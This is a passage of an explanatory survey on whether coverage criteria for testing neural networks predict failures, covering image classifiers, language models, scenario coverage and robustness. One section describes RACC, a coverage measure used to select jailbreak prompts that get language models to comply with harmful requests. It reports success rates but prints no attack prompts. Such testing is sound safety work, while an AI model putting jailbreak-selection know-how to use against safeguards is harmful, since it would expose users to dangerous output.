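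The other reason is the kind of failure researchers count. An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, that an algorithm has changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. A natural error is an unaltered input that the network gets wrong, such as a foggy image in which a detector misses a pedestrian. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out that most studies of coverage had used adversarial inputs to validate their criteria. These inputs are mostly unrealistic, and a criterion that responds to them may not respond to natural errors. Earlier studies cited in the paper found a positive correlation between coverage and misclassified inputs when the test set contained adversarial inputs, but no significant correlation when it contained only natural ones.

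The distinction between natural and adversarial inputs matters for a component in a vehicle because the camera delivers natural inputs every second, while an attack, such as stickers on a road sign, is only a possibility.

### Better-covered networks are not more robust

Dong, Liu and colleagues ran the first large check in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each classifier with three algorithms and retrained it separately on the adversarial inputs from each attack, which produced 75 more networks. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU-hours.

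Dong and colleagues gave all the networks for a given dataset the same standard test images. They measured eight kinds of coverage, including neuron coverage, surprise coverage and the criteria of Ma and colleagues, and compared them with estimates of robustness. One estimate was the CLEVER score, which approximates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's classification. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

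Networks with higher neuron coverage had slightly lower CLEVER scores (tau between −0.16 and −0.29). The only positive correlation, between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score, was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. After retraining, the networks whose coverage had increased most with the adversarial inputs did not gain the most robustness.

This experiment compares networks, not test sets, so it can't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures in a given network. It does undermine the inference that a network is safer because its tests reached high coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan and colleagues, 2020) also casts doubt on the link between coverage and network quality.

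Dong and colleagues suspect that the criteria are too weak to tell robust networks from fragile ones. They cite *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), in which Li and colleagues reported that adversarial inputs occur throughout the regions into which the criteria divide a network's activations. If nearly every region contains failing inputs, reaching a new region accomplishes little, and one passing test in a region gives little assurance about the rest of it. Testers of ordinary software assume instead that inputs which run the same code tend to pass or fail together.

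### Test sets of equal size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether test sets with higher coverage contained more faults than other sets of the same size. They drew 60 random sets of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images.

They grouped the misclassified images into clusters by their features and by the mistake the network made, and counted the clusters that a test set reached. They did this rather than counting each image as a separate fault because a detector that misses fifty near-identical pedestrians in fog arguably has one problem. To check that a cluster corresponds to one fault, they retrained two networks on most of the images in a single cluster. Before retraining, the networks had misclassified every image in every cluster. Afterwards, they correctly classified, on average, 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, but only 28% and 30%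 of those from other clusters.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used geometric diversity as an alternative to coverage. It doesn't involve the network under test. A separate network, trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each image into a feature vector. The score is the squared volume of the shape that a test set's vectors span. Two nearly identical images have nearly parallel vectors, so together they span almost no volume.

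Each network has five correlations, one for each set size, and the table gives the lowest and highest for four of the networks. These are Spearman correlations, which also compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

| Network and images | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.13 to 0.19 |
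| LeNet-1, digits | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.22 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.36 |

Diversity was positively correlated with faults in every case. The correlation between coverage and faults was mostly near zero, although k-multisection coverage did about as well as diversity on the images of clothing. The study reports 140 correlations between faults and seven coverage criteria for these four networks, and about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. At least a dozen pass it, so coverage may be weakly related to faults. But the correlation can change sign with the size of the test set. On LeNet-1, strong activation coverage had a correlation of −0.28 with faults for sets of 100 images and 0.27 for sets of 200, both statistically significant.

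Diversity is not a strong predictor either, since a correlation between 0.25 and 0.39 accounts for only 6% to 15% of the variation in rank. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether this correlation arises only because the diversity score and the fault clusters both depend on image features, which could lead a varied set to reach more clusters of any kind. They clustered all the test images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and found that sets that reached more of these general clusters did not reach significantly more fault clusters in any of eight checks. The correlation is therefore modest but fairly solid, and a tester can measure diversity without access to the network's activations.

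### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC, the measure based on how a layer's activations vary together, to overcome the weaknesses of earlier criteria. They listed eight requirements for a good criterion, and NLC is the only one that meets them all. They also claimed that NLC is better than earlier criteria for assessing test sets. Scores on different scales can't be compared directly, so they decided in advance which test sets should score higher and checked which criteria ranked them that way.

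One expected ordering concerned diversity. The standard set of 10,000 test images should score highest, followed by a set of 100,000 images made by adding random noise to copies of just 100 of them, and then by a set of 10,000 such copies. Another expected ordering concerned failures. A set of adversarial images should score higher than the standard set, which should score higher than 1,000 images from failed attacks, where the adversarial changes had not altered the network's answer. Many criteria ranked the adversarial images first, but only NLC ranked the failed attacks below the standard set.

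*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, April 2026), a critical review, rejected both NLC and the method used to judge it. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote the review, had earlier proposed surprise coverage, a competitor of NLC, but readers can check the review's main objection with mental arithmetic.

Suppose that two tests give a neuron the activations 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests at 5 and −5 lowers the variance, and with it the score, to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if those at 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if those at 10 and −10 run first, because the later two are then ignored.

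Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of the tests affects the score by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The lowest score was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.5% and 10.4% below it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every case, so a score summed over all layers mostly reflects the last one. Criteria that count items, such as neuron coverage or strong activation coverage, do not depend on the order of the tests, because an item stays covered once any test covers it.

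Kim and colleagues also make a more basic objection to the orderings, arguing that coverage is not the same thing as the ability to reveal failures. A test set made up entirely of odd cases may expose many failures and still leave most ordinary inputs untested, so it need not have higher coverage. They also dispute that failed attacks are poor tests, because the changes push images towards the point where the network's answer flips. To show this, they made 101 deliberately flawed versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The standard test set exposed 44 and a set of failed attacks exposed 46. The difference is far too small to show that failed attacks are better, but it is enough to contradict an ordering that was supposed to serve as ground truth.

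Their case against the diversity ordering is weaker. They compared the average activations of the standard test images with those of noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images and found them very close. When the 100 images all came from one cluster, the difference was nearly 200 times larger. But close averages don't show that the noisy copies are as diverse as the standard images. A hundred well-chosen photographs, each copied a hundred times without noise, could pass the same check.

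Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on real faults that developers have encountered or on faults that researchers have planted. Nobody has yet compiled a comprehensive collection of real faults.

### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, many of them tiny. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results on coverage in three language models, BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are small and old by 2026 standards. A language model processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation for each token. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations across tokens, so a neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long text may have a low average.

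Later experiments controlled for the size of the test set, which the early ones did not. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and added 5,000 adversarial versions, with misspellings or substituted words that changed the model's answer. Separately, they added to the original texts 5,000 versions with similar alterations that left the answer unchanged. If coverage responds to failures, the adversarial versions should raise it clearly more than the others.

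On Llama-2, one set of adversarial texts raised boundary coverage, the share of activation limits that the tests exceed, from 45.0% to 67.5%. But for models of Llama's type, the harmless alterations raised it by an average of 21.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 22.1 points from the adversarial ones. Across all the criteria and models, the adversarial texts added only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. This difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so it is probably real, but it is of little use to a tester. The experiment doesn't cover natural errors, because the model had classified all the starting texts correctly.

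Ren and colleagues then adapted Yuan and colleagues' diversity ordering to text. The three test sets were:

- the 5,000 original texts
- a larger set of slightly altered copies of a small sample of those texts
- a set of 5,000 such copies.

Coverage should be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smallest set of copies. In a further test, on the balance of categories, coverage should be lowest for 2,500 texts from one category, higher for 5,000 from the same category, and highest for 5,000 split equally between two categories. The table shows how often each criterion produced the expected order. The causal criterion measures the share of connections between neurons where the tests reveal that one neuron influences the other.

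| Criterion | Diversity, classification | Diversity, text generation | Balance of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, three thresholds | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| k-multisection, three settings | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Boundary coverage | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Strong activation coverage | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC, two versions | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Causal criterion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
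| All | 26 of 33 | 18 of 22 | 30 of 33 |

NLC does worst on the kind of ordering that its inventors devised to show its strength. One of its three successes in the first column is doubtful, because the published averages are 0.479 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger set of copies, which is the wrong way round. Neuron coverage does badly at low thresholds because there is little room for differences. On BERT, the original texts already cover 99.9% or more of the neurons at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5.

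The other criteria can usually distinguish thousands of different texts from thousands of near-copies. This ability is modest, because near-copies are easy to detect without looking inside the model. These orderings also don't involve any failures.

### Coverage along safety-related directions

The neurons that help determine whether a language model refuses a dangerous request also handle grammar, geography and cooking. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage only in the part of the model's activity that is relevant to safety. The requirement under test is that the model refuses harmful requests, and a failure is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to comply.

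RACC starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts from various categories. Wei and colleagues record the activations that these prompts produce in four middle layers. They then extract 64 directions in each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the model Vicuna, one direction responded most strongly to prompts about weapons and another to prompts about self-harm. A new prompt then has 64 scores per layer, one for each direction, instead of many thousands of activations.

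Six criteria summarise these scores for a test set. Three apply older ideas to directions instead of neurons. They count the directions that exceed a threshold, the directions that rank among the strongest for some prompt, and the ranges of strength that the prompts reach. The other three count pairs of directions that are active together, clusters of similar prompts that the tests reach, and clusters with at least one test unusually far from the centre.

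Wei and colleagues tried RACC on three models with 7 billion parameters and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They began with a basic set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of various kinds. The table shows the average change in a combined RACC score and in a combined score for five neuron-level criteria, including neuron coverage and NLC.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
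|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases of prompts in the set | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raise the neuron-level score most, even though they are nearly useless for testing refusals. They differ from everything already in the set, and any difference raises neuron-level coverage. They barely change the RACC score, partly because RACC's directions come from harmful prompts, so harmless ones can be expected to score low along them. On average, jailbreaks raise the RACC score more than other harmful prompts do, but the size of the gap varies. On Vicuna with SorryBench, jailbreaks raised the combined RACC score by 7.63% and ordinary harmful prompts by 7.62%.

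A selection experiment gives better evidence that RACC can predict failures. Wei and colleagues assembled a pool of jailbreak attempts, 70% of which had failed, and used each score to choose the order in which to pick batches of prompts. They rated each order with a number that averages 0.5 for random orders and is higher when successful attacks come earlier. The combined RACC score reached 0.66 and the neuron-level score 0.56. The first half of the prompts picked using RACC contained 110 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 using the neuron-level score. Each batch came from a single category of harm, so RACC may partly have been detecting which categories the models handle badly.

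In another experiment, half the pool consisted of paraphrases and harmless prompts, so 50% of randomly selected prompts would have been useful. After half the batches on SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected with RACC were useful. The neuron-level score did worse than random selection, at 25%.

### Tests with the same gaps as the training data

Rob Ashmore, a co-author of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, and Alec Banks object that high coverage may mean only that the tests have the same gaps as the training data. Better statistics would not remove this objection.

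The toy network from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. Its second neuron computes h2 = relu(x2 − x1). Suppose that x2 never exceeded x1 by more than 0.5 in the training data. In k-multisection coverage, the neuron's range then runs from 0 to 0.5. Tests drawn from the same source can reach every section of that range, giving the neuron full coverage. The input (0, 3), which gives an activation of 3, is missing from both the training data and the tests, but the score doesn't reflect this gap. A pedestrian detector trained and tested on daytime pictures could reach full coverage in the same way.

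Code coverage avoids this problem because its list of items comes from the program, so it exposes the workshop routine in the braking software. The items in k-multisection coverage come from the training data, so a situation missing from the data adds nothing to the list. Plain neuron coverage takes its items from the network, but ordinary inputs may cover nearly all of them, as they do in BERT.

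Boundary and strong activation coverage count activations beyond the training range, such as (0, 3), but a tester cannot tell from an uncovered boundary that the missing situation is night-time. Other inputs can also easily cover that boundary. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, harmless misspellings and word changes pushed neurons past their limits almost as often as adversarial ones did. A tester could therefore cover many boundaries with noisy daytime pictures and never test the detector at night.

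RACC has the same weakness more severely, because its directions depend on which harms its calibration set contains. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm at a time and compared test sets of equal size and variety. The combined score was 10% lower when one of the two categories in the test set was absent from the calibration set, and 25% lower when both were. As they argue, this proves that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it also means that tests for a kind of harm missing from the calibration set would tend to lower the score, even though they may be the tests most needed.

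### Choosing and generating tests

Defenders of coverage can accept most of this, because a criterion that can't certify a test set as thorough may still help to choose the next test. Despite their criticism, Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful for guiding test-generation tools, apart from the problem that its score can fall.

Ren and colleagues tested this idea with a search that starts from 1,000 texts and alters them at random, for instance by swapping in synonyms or changing tenses. If an altered text changes the model's answer, the search records a failure. If the answer stays the same but coverage rises, the search keeps the text to alter again later. They compared this search with random alteration alone, generating 10,000 texts each time.

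| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance. With all three criteria, the search found 29% more failures than random alteration and took about four and a half minutes of extra computing time. On text generation, the guided search took about two extra hours and also lowered a standard measure of output quality by 10.7%, compared with 7.1% for random alteration.

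Part of the gain may come from altering texts repeatedly rather than from coverage. The guided search alters some texts more than once, while the random version, as Ren and colleagues describe it, alters only the original texts. Repeated alterations move a text further from the original, which makes the answer more likely to change. They also make it more likely that the meaning has changed and the new answer is correct. Comparing the guided search with one that keeps altered texts at random for further alteration would separate the effect of coverage from that of repeated alteration.

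*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem with images. According to Kim and colleagues, its experiments showed that raising neuron coverage can be counterproductive, because it may lead to less natural inputs and can even coincide with finding fewer faults.

When a guided search finds a failure, developers can act on it whatever the coverage score, provided that the altered input is realistic and keeps its meaning. If the search finds no failures, the score gives them little reason to believe that none exist.

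## Can coverage be defined over inputs and outputs instead?

Coverage defined over inputs counts the situations that the tests tried instead of the neurons that fired. An engineer who learns that no test included fog knows what to film, but would have little idea what test to add after learning only that a particular neuron never exceeded its threshold. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends switching from neuron coverage to input coverage. Kuhn considers neuron coverage an indirect measure, with no clear relation to how well a network handles its inputs.

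Input coverage also stays the same when developers retrain the network, which they may do every day. Neuron coverage can change for reasons unrelated to the tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) gives the example of the sigmoid, an activation function whose output is always above zero. In a network built from sigmoids, a single input can cover nearly every neuron.

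### Counting situations

The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, is the natural source for a list of situations to test. Engineers divide it into factors, such as weather, and give each factor a few values. Scenario coverage is the share of the combinations of these values that appear in at least one test.

Suppose that a pedestrian detector's domain has four factors: weather (clear, rain, snow or fog), light (day, dusk or night), road (freeway, rural or city) and traffic (quiet or busy). They give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 full combinations, which a team could test one by one. But ten factors with four values each would give more than a million. Testers therefore usually count combinations of only a few factors at a time:

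```
k-way coverage = (combinations of k factor values that appear in at least one test)
                 / (possible combinations of k factor values)
```

With *k* = 2, the detector's four factors give 53 pairs of values: 12 of weather and light, 12 of weather and road, 8 of weather and traffic, 9 of light and road, 6 of light and traffic, and 6 of road and traffic. (The ten larger factors would give only 720.) Each test has one kind of weather and one kind of light, so covering the 12 pairs of weather and light takes at least 12 tests. Twelve are also enough to cover all 53 pairs:

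| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | freeway, quiet | rural, busy | city, quiet |
| **Rain** | rural, busy | city, quiet | freeway, busy |
| **Snow** | city, quiet | freeway, busy | rural, quiet |
| **Fog** | freeway, busy | rural, quiet | city, busy |

The argument for covering combinations of factors comes from accidents. Kuhn cites one in which a camera failed to recognise a truck because of two factors, the truck's white colour and the bright sky behind it, and another in which rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun together hid street signs and pedestrians. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues add in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that even perfect structural coverage of the code would reveal little about how the system responds to such rare inputs.

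Besides the score, the tester gets a list of the untested combinations. In one of Kuhn's examples, four tests of four yes/no factors cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. Two of the factors have the same value as each other in every test, so two of their four combinations are untested.

The same method could be applied to a language model that should refuse harmful requests. The factors might be the category of harm, the language of the prompt, and whether the request is made directly or as part of a story. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with RACC, tests for a category of harm that was missing from the calibration prompts lowered the score. In a table of factors, that category would appear as an empty row if someone had listed it.

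### What full pairwise coverage misses

Suppose the detector fails only in fog at night on rural roads, which have no street lamps. The 12 tests include fog at night in the city, fog at dusk on a rural road, and snow at night on a rural road. They cover every pair of conditions involved in the failure, and the detector passes them all.

The 12 tests cover 48 of the 102 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 102 takes at least 36 tests, half of the full 72. Kuhn's advice to look for problems among the untested combinations is good, but the inference on one of the slides that the code works for the tested ones is too strong for a neural network. One photograph of a city street on a foggy night covers that combination, but the network may still fail on another such photograph with a pedestrian in darker clothes.

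An unlisted factor is a bigger problem because it doesn't lower the score. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe a case from a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from trains. They listed labels for the weather (sunny, rainy and cloudy) and for objects in the scene, and found that the test images covered 712 of the 714 pairs, or 99.7%.

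They then added artificial fog to all the test images. The network's score, which measures how well the regions it marks overlap with the correct ones, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Pairwise coverage had been almost complete, but it had not revealed this weakness because fog was not on the list.

### Combinations that the training data lacked

The same counting can compare two datasets. Kuhn and colleagues measure how many of the combinations in a new dataset never occurred in the training data:

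```
never-seen share = (combinations in the new data but not in the training data)
                   / (combinations in the new data)
```

Kuhn applies this to networks that detect aircraft in satellite images. A network trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a network trained on only 10,849 images of Northern California did just as well on images of Southern California. This is surprising because more training data should normally help.

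The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges, which gives 594 possible pairs of ranges from different features. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. By this measure, the northern dataset was more varied even though it was smaller, and the network trained on it encountered fewer pairs that were absent from its training data.

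This explanation is sensible, but it explains a single result that the researchers already knew, and Kuhn describes further empirical studies as planned. The measure also counts each pair once, however often it occurs, so a never-seen share of 12% does not mean that 12% of the images were unfamiliar. The measure is practical because it doesn't require labels or running the network, so a team could compute it before moving a component to a new city.

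### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

Sahu and Carlan use scenario coverage as one step in a larger process, which they adapt from defect-based testing of ordinary software. There, a good test is one that can reveal a potential defect at reasonable cost, and testers start from kinds of defect that tend to recur, such as division by zero. For a network, the process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the test data, such as scenario coverage, and identify the kind of defect it can expose.
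2. Compute the measure, and collect more data if it falls short of its target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If its performance drops, the new tests are exposing weaknesses.
4. Repeat with another measure, to look for other kinds of defect.

This was tried on a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test images. The situations covered did not include snow, so artificial snow was added, and the network then missed 32.6%.

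The third step has a weakness, because performance also drops on images that make no sense. Sahu and Carlan recognise part of this problem, noting that a coverage tool may require sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, and that engineers should filter such combinations by how likely they are in real life. But they also altered images to produce combinations of neuron activations that the test set lacked, and the network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in the altered images. Because this result is so extreme, the first check should be whether a person could still recognise the signs.

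### Tests that no camera could produce

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) measures how often three test-generation tools, including Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore, produce such inputs when run on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers.

The researchers judged whether an image was valid using a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. After training on digits, the pair rebuilds digits well and most other images badly, so the quality of the rebuilt image gives an estimate of how probable the original is. For handwritten digits, the researchers set the limit for validity at the value that best separated digits from pictures of clothing.

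By this test, 42% of the generated images were invalid on average, including all of those from one tool, DeepConcolic. The invalid images scored at least as high on coverage as the valid ones in 72% of the comparisons, which used neuron coverage and three of Ma and colleagues' criteria. On the smallest network, DeepXplore's valid images covered 38.5% of the neurons and its invalid images covered 55.8%, so a tester who relied on the score would prefer the invalid images.

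The 42% figure depends on how inputs were classified as valid. The study used another network for this, rather than a person or a model of a camera, and counted inputs as valid if they were similar to the training data. An unreadable, smeared digit differs from the training data, but so does a real pedestrian carrying a mattress. A filter strict enough to remove all meaningless inputs may also remove rare situations that the component will encounter.

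### Coverage on a learned map

Testers can also use the encoder to avoid listing factors, if the few numbers it produces already describe how images vary, such as in the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes. They can treat those numbers as coordinates in a space of valid inputs and measure how much of that space the tests reach. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) had already moved coverage from individual neurons to a space of features.

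Byun and colleagues define manifold combination coverage on such a map. (A manifold is the mathematical name for the surface on which they assume real images lie.) They divide each of *d* coordinates into *k* ranges, placed so that each range contains an equal share of the training images:

```
manifold combination coverage = (cells that contain at least one test) / k^d
```

In an illustration, Byun and colleagues divided each of two coordinates into ten ranges. Their 45 handwritten digits, which deliberately excluded 2s and 6s, reached 34 of the 100 cells. When they used the decoder to turn empty cells into images, some showed the missing 2s and 6s, which makes these gaps easier to interpret than anything neuron coverage offers.

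To test whether the criterion selects failing tests, they drew images at random from a large pool and kept each one that increased coverage, up to a set number of tests. None of the images were used in training, and many of the digits and photographs contained realistic corruptions. The table gives the share of selected tests that made the network fail, across three networks for each task. The last column gives results for a method that ignores coverage and picks the images for which the network's predictions are least certain.

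| Task | Random selection | Manifold coverage | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11% | 11–12% | 25–43% |
| Steering from a car's camera | 16–17% | 31–65% | 56–78% |

(One published figure for random selection on the photographs, 1.1%, is probably a misprint for 11.1%, and the table leaves it out.)

Manifold coverage was worse than chance on digits, no better than chance on photographs, and much better on driving. Byun and colleagues attribute the driving result to the training and test pictures coming from different circumstances, which gave a criterion that looks for novelty something to find. That is encouraging for vehicles, where such shifts matter most. But selecting images on which the network was uncertain found more failures in every case, and combining this method with any coverage criterion made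 it worse. Selecting by uncertainty only works on an existing pool of images, though, and does not show what the pool lacks.

In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) add a filter that discards invalid images before counting. They also count combinations of three coordinates at a time, as in combinatorial testing, because the number of combinations of all the coordinates quickly becomes too large.

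The measure was tested on artificial pictures of simple shapes whose true shape, size, rotation and position are known. Pictures of two sizes reached 60.6% coverage. Adding about 12,000 pictures of a third size raised this to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more pictures of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. In 585 of 750 such comparisons, a batch with something new raised coverage more than a batch of similar pictures roughly nine times as large. The measure therefore responds much more to variety than to quantity, although it failed on rotation, partly because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

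They report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of failing inputs, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. They built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of failing inputs could fall, and they did not compare sets of equal size.

The score also depends on choices unrelated to the tests. Dola and colleagues divided each coordinate into 20 ranges because this kept the standard test sets below 80% and left room for improvement. The same random test sets scored higher on some maps than on others. Of 2,000 generated images, one filter accepted 1,628, another 1,686 and a third 1,845.

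*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) describes a tool that works in the opposite direction, choosing points that cover every required combination on the map and decoding them into new test images. The resulting score is 100% by construction, so it is not independent evidence that the tests are thorough.

A learned map saves engineers from writing a list, but like k-multisection coverage, it has the same gaps as the training data. If that data contains no night-time pictures, a strict filter may even reject such pictures as invalid.

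### Counting regions of the output

*Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) defines coverage over a classifier's co-domain, the set of its possible outputs. It divides this set into a grid with one row for each class and one column for each band of confidence. If the network classifies a picture of a ship as a truck with 68.9% confidence, the picture falls in the truck row and the 60–70% column.

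```
co-domain coverage = (cells that contain at least one test) / (all cells)
```

They noticed that a network's correct answers usually have high confidence, while its mistakes are spread over the whole confidence range. A search that tries to fill the grid should therefore find many mistakes. Their tool, CoDoFuzz, blurs, rotates or otherwise alters images in ways that should not change the right answer, and keeps the altered images that fall in a cell that still has room.

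Gupta and colleagues ran the same search with ten other criteria, including neuron coverage, surprise coverage and NLC. The table shows the average number of failures in the final test sets and how many kinds of mistake they contained. Mistaking a ship for a truck is one kind, and with ten classes there are 90 possible kinds.

| Images | Failures: co-domain | Failures: best rival | Failures: neuron coverage | Kinds: co-domain | Kinds: best rival |
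|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,487 | 842 | 1 | 57 | 50 |
| Clothing | 2,384 | 2,227 | 2 | 55 | 51 |
| House numbers | 2,425 | 1,992 | 213 | 72 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,496 | 1,756 | 62 | 83 | 84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,704 | 2,762 | 146 | 1,059 | 891 |
| ImageNet | 5,206 | 3,143 | 286 | 1,660 | 1,119 |

Co-domain coverage found the most failures on all six datasets and the most kinds of mistake on five. Some of this advantage must come from keeping more tests. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many tests each criterion kept, but the limits were very different. Neuron coverage keeps a test only if it covers a new neuron, so the set for the digit classifier, which has 236 neurons, could never exceed 236 tests. The co-domain grid allowed ten tests per cell, with room for about 9,000 in the cells that a ten-class network can reach.

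Much of the rest probably comes from looking for uncertain answers, which Byun and colleagues found effective without any coverage criterion. The grid is therefore a poor tool for finding confident mistakes. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise bears and labels a dog as a bear with 99% confidence, the picture lands in the same cell as correctly classified bears. Once that cell is full, the search discards any further pictures that land in it. A full grid shows that the network has produced every kind of answer, but the tests may still not have included a foggy night.

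### Why there may never be enough images

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that in most domains nobody can show that a set of test images represents the world. It cites a conservative estimate that a camera could take at least 10<sup>400</sup> different photographs at 1200 × 1200 pixels, so any dataset contains almost none of them.

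A tiny random sample can still be informative, as in a good opinion poll. But nobody has a list of all possible images to draw from. Dataset makers choose some categories and fill each one with what they can find, often through a search engine. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and it works only if the selection within each category is close to random.

The table of 12 driving situations has the same weakness. A team can fill the cell for fog at night with pictures from one street on one evening. Dividing the cell further, by street or by month, leaves the same problem in the smaller cells.

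Collecting more images doesn't help either. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of the images it will process in use, and the collectors are twice as likely to pick up an image it gets right as one it gets wrong, because clear pictures are easier to find. The measured accuracy will be about 95%, whether they collect ten thousand images or a billion. They can't correct for the factor of two because they can't infer it from the dataset.

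Goldman and Tsotsos also calculate that an estimate accurate to within five percentage points would require half of all possible images, but this doesn't follow, because they assume a correlation of 0.1 between whether an image is in the dataset and whether the network is right about it. By their own formula, the correlation for a dataset of a billion images out of 10<sup>20</sup> could not exceed about 0.000003. They are right that one cannot tell from the dataset alone whether the error from biased collection is large or small.

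They support it with evidence that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers built by the same process as the originals. They also allow exceptions. For example, a hospital can treat all the X-rays it takes in a year as a random sample of its future X-rays, if it assumes that its X-rays change little from year to year. Extending the result to other hospitals requires a further assumption.

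This argument refutes the claim that a dataset covers everything relevant, and it undermines any failure rate computed from a convenient collection of images. It is weaker against a list of factors, which supports only the more modest claim that the team tried these situations, for these reasons, and has not tried others. Anyone who knows railways can read the weather labels in Sahu and Carlan's example and notice that fog is missing, a gap nobody could have found by reading neuron activations or the coordinates of a learned map.

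Sahu and Carlan therefore treat collecting test data as work that continues as long as the component is in use. When operation reveals a new situation, engineers add it to the list and test it. Until then, they rely on a runtime monitor, a separate program that rejects inputs unlike those seen before. In the stop-sign example, the network missed 7.9% of the snowy signs that the monitor let through, compared with 32.6% without a monitor. Sahu and Carlan do not report how many images the monitor rejected, and a car on a freeway still needs to perceive the road when an image is rejected.

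## Should robustness mean no failing input nearby, or few of them?

A test on one photograph of a foggy street shows how a network handles that photograph. The camera's next picture will differ slightly because of sensor noise or a raindrop on the lens, and a vandal could stick tape on a road sign. A network is robust at an input if changes like these don't make it fail. Some researchers define this as having no failing inputs nearby and others as having few, so a network can meet the second definition but not the first.

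### Every change, or almost every change

Worst-case robustness means that no permitted change to an input makes the component fail. Probabilistic robustness means that a randomly drawn permitted change rarely does, with the limit κ (kappa) stating how rarely:

```
worst-case robustness at x:
    output(x') = output(x) for every x' within distance ε of x

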